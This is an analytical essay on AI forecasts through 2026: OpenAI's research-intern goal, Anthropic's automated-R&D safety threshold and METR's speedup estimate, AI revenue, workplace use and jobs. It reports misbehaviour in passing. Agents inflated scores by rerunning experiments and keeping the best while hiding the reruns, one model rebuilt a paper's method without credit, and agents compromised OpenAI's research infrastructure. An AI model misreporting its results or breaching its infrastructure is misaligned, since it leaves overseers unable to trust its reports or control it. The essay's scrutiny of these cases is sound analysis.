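Two independent studies gave agents harder assignments than OpenAI's definition requires. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

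Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, some close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. On the persona question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They repeatedly asked an AI reviewer for criticism, and it raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

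The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistical matters such as a bug in the agent software. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern requires carrying out research tasks but not choosing the research direction.

Weeks before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators, who study AI professionally, for forecasts. The median forecasts were a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better and a 60% chance of at least some findings that would interest the authors. Only the second happened, which gives Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors underestimated the agents' engineering ability, wrongly expecting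 them to get stuck in a loop they couldn't escape.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The AI as Normal Technology team acknowledges in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it is known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The team did repeat one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

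*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, describes a test scored by a numerical measure instead of human graders. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. It also seemed to copy older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

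Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best result. This raises the reported score even when the method is useless. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention them, so the researchers had to check everything. An intern that needs this much checking is less useful, since the supervisor's time is a large part of what it is supposed to save.

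GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it, but it still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out both remain difficult. They also found that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. The AI company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline on one such task, speeding up the training of a small language model. In a later round with newer models and no internet access, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) looked at everyday work instead, and found that these two models and four others all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

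Most of the agents in the two research studies ran on older models than OpenAI's staff were using by September. Because progress is quick, the results may understate what the company's internal models could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

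### Which version of the goal OpenAI met

| Possible meaning of "research intern" | Met by September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Carries out well-defined tasks of a few hours under human direction | Yes |
| Also carries out some tasks of a few days (OpenAI's September definition) | Probably, at an unknown success rate |
| Speeds up human research significantly (the 2025 roadmap) | Probably, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how much |
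| Takes a specific problem from start to finish alone (the S5 Labs account) | Sometimes, when a computer can score the result |
| Answers an open question well enough for a top conference | Probably not |

Few human interns would pass the last test on their own in six days, so it would be unfair to hold OpenAI to it. The comparison with a person is also flawed. An agent can debug a computer cluster and run a hundred experiments overnight, but it may then abandon the best idea after five hours, a mistake a good supervisor would quickly teach an intern to avoid.

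### What the result says about OpenAI's foresight

OpenAI deserves some credit for its October 2025 roadmap. Anyone who took it seriously, and expected agents to be doing a large amount of routine research work within a year, was well prepared for what happened. But reaching the target is weak evidence that the company forecasts well.

Suppose labs with good foresight meet their forecast dates 80% of the time, and labs with poor foresight do so 40% of the time. A success then doubles the odds that a lab has good foresight. Now suppose both kinds of lab can move staff and chips onto the project, decide near the deadline what counts as success, and grade themselves, so that they succeed 95% and 90% of the time. A success now raises the odds by only about 6%, because labs with poor foresight succeed almost as often as labs with good foresight.

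A missed date could also be misleading. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. If the pause had lasted until winter and made OpenAI miss its date, the miss would have resulted from a safety decision, not from Altman misjudging the technology in 2025.

It would be much better evidence if OpenAI correctly forecast a rival's score on a test that Epoch AI designs and grades. OpenAI couldn't reassign the rival's staff or rewrite the test to make its forecast come true, so it would have to be right about how fast the technology was improving.

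The second goal is already developing the same problem. In the livestream Altman said OpenAI would "define what that means" for a true automated researcher, and the roadmap called for a fully autonomous system. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision", and it reported "strong progress" towards having one by March 2028. Unless OpenAI publishes a test well before then, preferably one that someone else will grade, it will again be able to choose the definition after it knows what it has built.

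## Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research

OpenAI evaluated its research intern itself. Outsiders had a much better chance to check Anthropic's 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, because METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and then published their own estimate. One of Anthropic's safety rules depends on the size of this speedup.

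### The threshold

The rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 contains a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. An acceleration counts as dramatic under two conditions:

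- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

In March 2025 Anthropic described a similar threshold as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, the amount of compute a lab would have needed to reach a model's performance with older algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration of a year of normal progress, a lab trains with three times as much compute and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, the lab would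 make two normal years of progress in one, and its effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

The words "or expects" allow a forecast to trigger the rule. Without them, Anthropic would have to measure the acceleration first, which takes several models because capability scores are noisy. By then the faster research would have been under way for months. A forecast also leaves time to prepare the safeguards that go with the threshold. These include ambitious security projects and complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI would search for threats.

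The policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling has to be or how soon it has to come. A lab that saw a 40% chance of it happening within a year could honestly say it didn't expect a doubling, although 40% would be a good reason to start preparing.

### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

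The next report, published in August, covered models up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

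METR's criticism is fair. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a central estimate just below two would mean nearly a 50% chance that the true figure was above two. The chance is lower if the estimate was probably too high, as Anthropic believed, but readers of the public version had no way to know how close the estimate was to two.

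On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The review appeared almost four months after the date the report covered. A lab working at double the normal pace would make nearly eight months of normal progress in that time.

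### How METR measured the pace

METR published its own assessment the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

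The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9 mentioned earlier, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

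These assumptions matter because an index has no natural unit. Suppose a lab's best score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, so the rate of progress appears to have doubled. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than their scores on the index imply, and the second gain should have been 12 points, progress sped up by only a fifth.

METR also had to choose an arrival date for unreleased models, and used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with the model Mythos, after which progress returned to its old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation much less likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

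The AECI may miss improvements specific to research. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model, which Anthropic called Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month's progress. But on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Most of the METR team concluded from all this, and from non-public evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Greenblatt meant the same quantity, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 1.5 if the true figure is 2, but about right if it is 1.3.

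### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

The interviews gave mixed evidence on AI's role in the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

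The best alternative explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced them, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to be driving the acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

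METR's result of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, gives this explanation some support. METR itself offered two other explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Its view that AI wasn't the main cause at first also fits nostalgebraist's account of late 2025, but the two disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then. A late switch to reasoning models could also explain the continued fast progress, unless the redacted evidence rules it out.

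The explanation also shows that the policy is ambiguous. Anthropic must compare its progress with the fastest sustained rate "we've observed" without much help from AI, but the policy doesn't specify whether other companies' progress counts. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace compared with its own earlier models, but by nostalgebraist's reading of the data, it is moving only somewhat faster than OpenAI did after 2024.

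### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

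METR repeated this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

The public can see the benchmark analysis and its range of results, but not why METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The safety threshold depends partly on that attribution. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. The missing evidence may not settle either question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it.

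The material Anthropic showed METR included numerical forecasts of a future model's metrics, so an outside organisation has seen some of Anthropic's internal forecasts before the outcome. If METR can return once that model exists, it could compare the forecasts with the results, even if the figures stay confidential.

### Meeting the threshold on a forecast

In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not its observations of current models. It therefore didn't have to decide whether an observed 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, counted as a doubling.

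The words "or expects" are meant to let Anthropic declare the threshold met as a precaution, before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic's statement is hard to score as a forecast because it includes no probability, expected rate or date by which the doubling should be visible.

It is also unclear what Anthropic now has to do. Under the policy, an outside organisation must review a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits important information. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy and publishes its comments. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. A company that has met the threshold because of future models could argue that none of its current models qualify. Anthropic's next report is due by mid-February 2027 under its schedule, and whether it commissions a full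 review will show how it interprets the rule.

### From a doubled pace to much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to work about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

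The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, each grows threefold a year. If training compute keeps growing threefold and the total has to grow 81-fold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). More generally, if algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by

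1 + 1/s

This is 3 when the share is a half and 2.5 when it is two-thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, in a formula economists call Cobb-Douglas:

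rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. After several months, researchers need even more help to keep up the faster pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. An estimate of ten means that AI helps as much as making researchers think, read and type ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because large teams are less efficient.

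The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table shows what the first two steps give for different overall rates, assuming that algorithms normally provide half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with normal | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
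| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, so the public evidence is compatible with anything from a modest speed-up of researchers to an enormous one. Cotra's assumption that labour and compute have equal weight matters about as much. Under that assumption, the exponent on labour is 0.5, and researchers have to be 6.3 times as fast for algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast. They have to be only 3.7 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7, but 21 times as fast if it is 0.3.

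Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Redwood Research had estimated that AI made engineers only 1.6 times faster in April. A rise from 1.6 to ten times in six months would be astonishing, so at least one of these estimates is probably far off.

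Cotra's larger concern is that faster researchers could build better AI, which would speed them up further. A simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Cotra's final step also contains a reason for caution, because if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, growing help from AI might only sustain the doubled pace.

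### Claude's rating of its own role

Anthropic has a more direct measure of how much research AI does, which it published in September as its R&D automation index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

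Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

Having Claude do the rating is a serious weakness. The investigator and the grader are separate copies, but they share much the same training, so they probably overlook many of the same things. Their evidence may also favour AI, because agents leave detailed logs while a researcher's thinking often leaves no record. If a newer version of Claude grades the work next year, a change in the ratings could come from the new grader rather than from the research. OpenAI's use of an AI system to judge its agents' sessions raises similar problems.

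The emoji polls suggest that people aren't reliable judges of this either. A useful check would be to have the people who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor measures like this one, which would help if the evaluators can inspect the underlying tasks.

The index also provides a rough test of Cotra's estimate. Suppose the index's percentages matched shares of working time, and the work Claude led took people no time. If the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up the remaining work 7.4 times. That is possible, since people do most of that work with AI, but it would take far more than occasional help.

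No one can extrapolate the index with much confidence either. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, with constant growth in the log-odds, reaches 50% in October 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

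### An earlier forecast of acceleration

A year before these measurements, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a large acceleration was. They defined it as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That means progress at three times the earlier rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a median probability of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

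The two groups' forecasts moved closer when they were asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. Even before assuming any acceleration, the experts' median was more than 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5% for each.

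Resolving the acceleration question would take a lot of judgement. A panel of experts would compare models' economic value, using benchmarks and other evidence. It would then estimate how much more compute developers would have needed to match a later model using an earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. The panel would have to rely on an estimate because nobody could afford to run the experiment for a large gap between models. METR describes the panel as theoretical, so someone would still have to convene it.

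METR's finding about Anthropic leaves the question open, because it covers one company for one year and shows only a twofold acceleration. METR's comparison period also starts in March 2024, just after the pilot's ends. Epoch AI's index had been rising 90% faster since April 2024. If the leading models as a group have since sped up by a further factor of 1.4, they are improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, and a second year at 3.3 times the original rate would bring the average to three. But if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each got the same boost at different times, these increases shouldn't be multiplied, and progress would still be only about 1.9 times as fast.

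The question could therefore be resolved as yes before the deadline, but not as no until the start of 2029. If the answer is yes, the experts' 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the superforecasters' 8% gets 0.85. If it is no, the scores are 0.04 and 0.006. Neither result would be good evidence about which kind of forecaster to trust, because there were so few participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude on other questions.

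## Forecasts of revenue, use and jobs

Revenue forecasts are among the easiest AI forecasts to check because companies keep accounts of what they earn, although they have some choice about which sales to include. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research are harder to check, since nobody can directly observe how fast the research would go without AI. Forecasts of AI use at work have to be checked against surveys, and the best-known forecast about jobs is years from its deadline.

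### What the companies told investors

Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* that OpenAI was telling investors in September 2024 to expect revenue of $3.7 billion that year and $11.6 billion in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years* describes an investor presentation that projected $25.6 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* reports that during 2025 the company expected $13 billion for that year and 2.3 times as much in 2026. Anthropic told investors in mid-2026 that its annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

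| What the company projected | When | Projection | Outcome | Outcome ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 revenue | September 2024 | $3.7bn | $3.7bn | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue | September 2024 | $11.6bn | $13.1bn | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's 2026 revenue | Autumn 2024 | $25.6bn | About $35bn (expected) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's 2026 revenue | 2025 | $29.9bn | About $35bn (expected) | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | October 2026 | About $70bn | About $50bn (end of November) | 0.7 |
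| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | Mid-2026 | Over $50bn | $65bn | Up to 1.3 |

The results for 2024 and 2025 come from leaked audited accounts, which Orland's *Leaked financial documents reveal OpenAI's revenues surge to $13B but losses mount* summarises. The $35 billion is OpenAI's own expectation from October, which 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* repeats from Bloomberg.

The first row tests little, because most of 2024 was over when OpenAI made the projection. The 2025 projection was good, since it predicted that revenue would triple and was only 11% too low. For 2026, OpenAI expected revenue to grow 2.3 times, down from 3.5 times in 2025, and it will probably grow about 2.7 times. If so, OpenAI's later projection was closer than the $46 billion that repeating 2025's growth would have given.

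OpenAI's long-range projections kept rising too. The 2024 presentation projected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, and the growth rates from 2025 imply $96 billion in 2028. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a projection of more than $280 billion for 2030. If a forecaster usually revises upward, the earlier forecasts were probably too cautious.

A company may prefer to give investors a revenue forecast it expects to beat. Revenue goals can also affect the terms of a deal. Hu and Cai's *OpenAI sees $11.6 billion revenue next year, offers Thrive chance to invest* reported that Thrive could invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI hit a revenue goal. Anthropic's July projection looks especially safe. Willison noted that its annualised revenue was already $47 billion in May, so passing $50 billion required only about 6% more growth.

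OpenAI's projection for the end of 2026 is the first in the table that looks too high. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue in late November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion by then.

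Anthropic also told investors to expect a profit, on an adjusted basis, in the third quarter of 2026. It reported an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Excluding stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, its profit margin was 15%, so the forecast was correct on the adjusted basis despite the operating loss.

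### A $17 billion forecast and its starting point

Outside forecasters did worse than OpenAI at forecasting 2025 revenue. A public survey at the end of 2024 asked people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025. The median answer was $16 billion, and Ajeya Cotra predicted about $17 billion. The organisers resolved the question at about $30.5 billion.

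The forecast was too low partly because the organisers gave forecasters a starting figure that was too low. They put the companies' total revenue at the end of 2024 at roughly $4.5 billion, but had used an OpenAI number from August. Epoch AI later put the correct total at $6.4 billion. Cotra had multiplied the starting figure by about 3.8 to get the forecast. Applying the same multiple to the corrected figure gives $24 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.26 instead of 1.8.

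Fortune reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024, compared with the $5.5 billion Epoch AI used. Using the $6 billion figure would give a third possible starting total of $6.9 billion and bring Cotra's forecast to $26 billion.

The starting figure doesn't change the official score, because Cotra answered $17 billion and the outcome was $30.5 billion, but it does matter for judging Cotra's skill. Combined revenue grew 3.1 times in 2024, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), and 4.7 times in 2025. Cotra's multiple of 3.8 was closer to the 2025 result than a baseline that repeated 2024's growth, but the bad starting figure hid this.

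Epoch AI doubts that the starting figure explains everything. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Some forecasters may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g over a year, then

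year-end annualised revenue ÷ revenue for the year = g ln g / (g − 1)

The ratio of year-end annualised revenue to revenue for the year is about 1.6 for a company that triples steadily over the year and 2.5 for one that grows ninefold. Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

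OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $17.7 billion during 2025, so Cotra's $17 billion would have been only $0.7 billion too low as a forecast of the year's revenue. Cotra did at first misread the question as asking for the year's revenue, but decided that this didn't excuse the forecast, because multiplying the survey's annualised starting figure gives an annualised forecast under either reading. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations for the survey's revenue forecasts and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year's revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell.

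### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

That total mixes two accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue in early October was therefore $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's.

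Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% in a day, partly because of the news that OpenAI normally uses the lower figure. The choice of measure also matters when checking a forecast. A prediction of $60 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI would have been $10 billion above the lower figure and $10 billion below the higher one.

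The superforecasters' miss doesn't depend on how revenue is counted. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion. A stricter count would have to remove about half of Anthropic's revenue to bring the total below $90 billion. The question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but the total would have to fall by nearly a third for the forecast to be right.

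Cotra's forecast for the same date, which again includes xAI, was $110 billion, with a 60% chance of between $60 billion and $300 billion. Repeating 2025's growth rate from $30 billion gives $141 billion, so extrapolating the trend is again performing very well. Todd's own median for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion, which he concedes may have been too optimistic.

In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely" outcome (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI extended the two companies' revenue trends and found that they would cross by mid-2026. It warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth.

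Anthropic had reached $47 billion by May, and OpenAI passed $40 billion only during the summer, so both forecasts look right. Anthropic was also ahead in the autumn, using the higher count of OpenAI's sales. Amodei's wording suggests a probability near 50%, so this is one of the few lab predictions that can be scored, at least roughly.

To avoid disputes like these, forecasters should name the data source and the accounting method in advance. Many use Epoch AI's public database, but it combines several kinds of revenue figure. Some are the latest month's revenue times twelve, some count only recurring sales, and Epoch AI calculates others from a whole quarter's revenue. For Anthropic, four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, well below the $81 billion the company reported a month later.

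### Use at work

Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Todd, a panel member, puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4, about the same error as in the median revenue forecast after correcting its starting point.

AI companies have much more detailed data, but it covers only their own products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by task, using the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. It also distinguishes conversations in which a person hands over a task from those in which the person and Claude work through it together. OpenAI's large usage study of September 2025 sorted ChatGPT messages by topic and by whether they were about work. It found that more than 70% of the messages were not about work, but it left out business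 accounts.

These studies measure shares of AI use, while economists usually want to know the share of work done with AI. If 40% of Claude conversations are about programming, programmers might be using it for 5% of their work or for half. The 40% can also rise because people stop asking Claude about other things. A company also can't observe people who use a rival's product or no AI at all.

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, while Gallup asks employees how often they use it, so the two surveys can give very different figures for the same workplace. If ten employees at a 1,000-person firm used AI for a tenth of their tasks, the Census survey would count the whole firm as a user, Gallup's method would count 1% of its employees, and a survey of tasks would find AI in about 0.1% of the firm's work. If those ten people ran coding agents all day, they could still produce more data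 for an AI company than hundreds of occasional users elsewhere.

Survey respondents forget what they used and may not realise that a familiar program contains AI. Usage records capture what people did and are available sooner. Anthropic plans to publish more detailed and more frequent data from the index to serve as "an early warning signal" of disruption. It also plans a monthly survey of how people think AI is affecting their work and what they expect next. Later answers from the same survey could be used to check those expectations, but a forecast about the whole economy should be resolved with data from outside the company.

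### Jobs and unemployment

The best-known forecast about jobs is Amodei's. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. The word "could" leaves the probability unspecified, as it does in Anthropic's submission to the White House.

HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke. Hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, nearly 50 times the number of those layoffs.

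The earliest date in Amodei's range has therefore passed without the rise in unemployment, but this is weak evidence against a rise later in the range. If he meant a 50% chance spread evenly over the four years, only an eighth of that probability fell before November 2026. Someone who started at 50% should now put the chance at about 47%.

One part of the warning could also come true without the other. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would raise unemployment by six points only if those jobs had made up 12% of the labour force, even if nobody who lost one found other work. Large losses among young office workers could therefore leave the national rate well below 10%. The unemployment rate also leaves out graduates who stay in education because they can't find a first job.

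The part about entry-level jobs has no agreed test. Someone would have to decide which jobs count as entry-level, and whether a job that a firm never created counts as one that AI eliminated. The unemployment figure is much easier to check, but a recession could also raise it, so a panel would have to judge how much of any rise AI caused.

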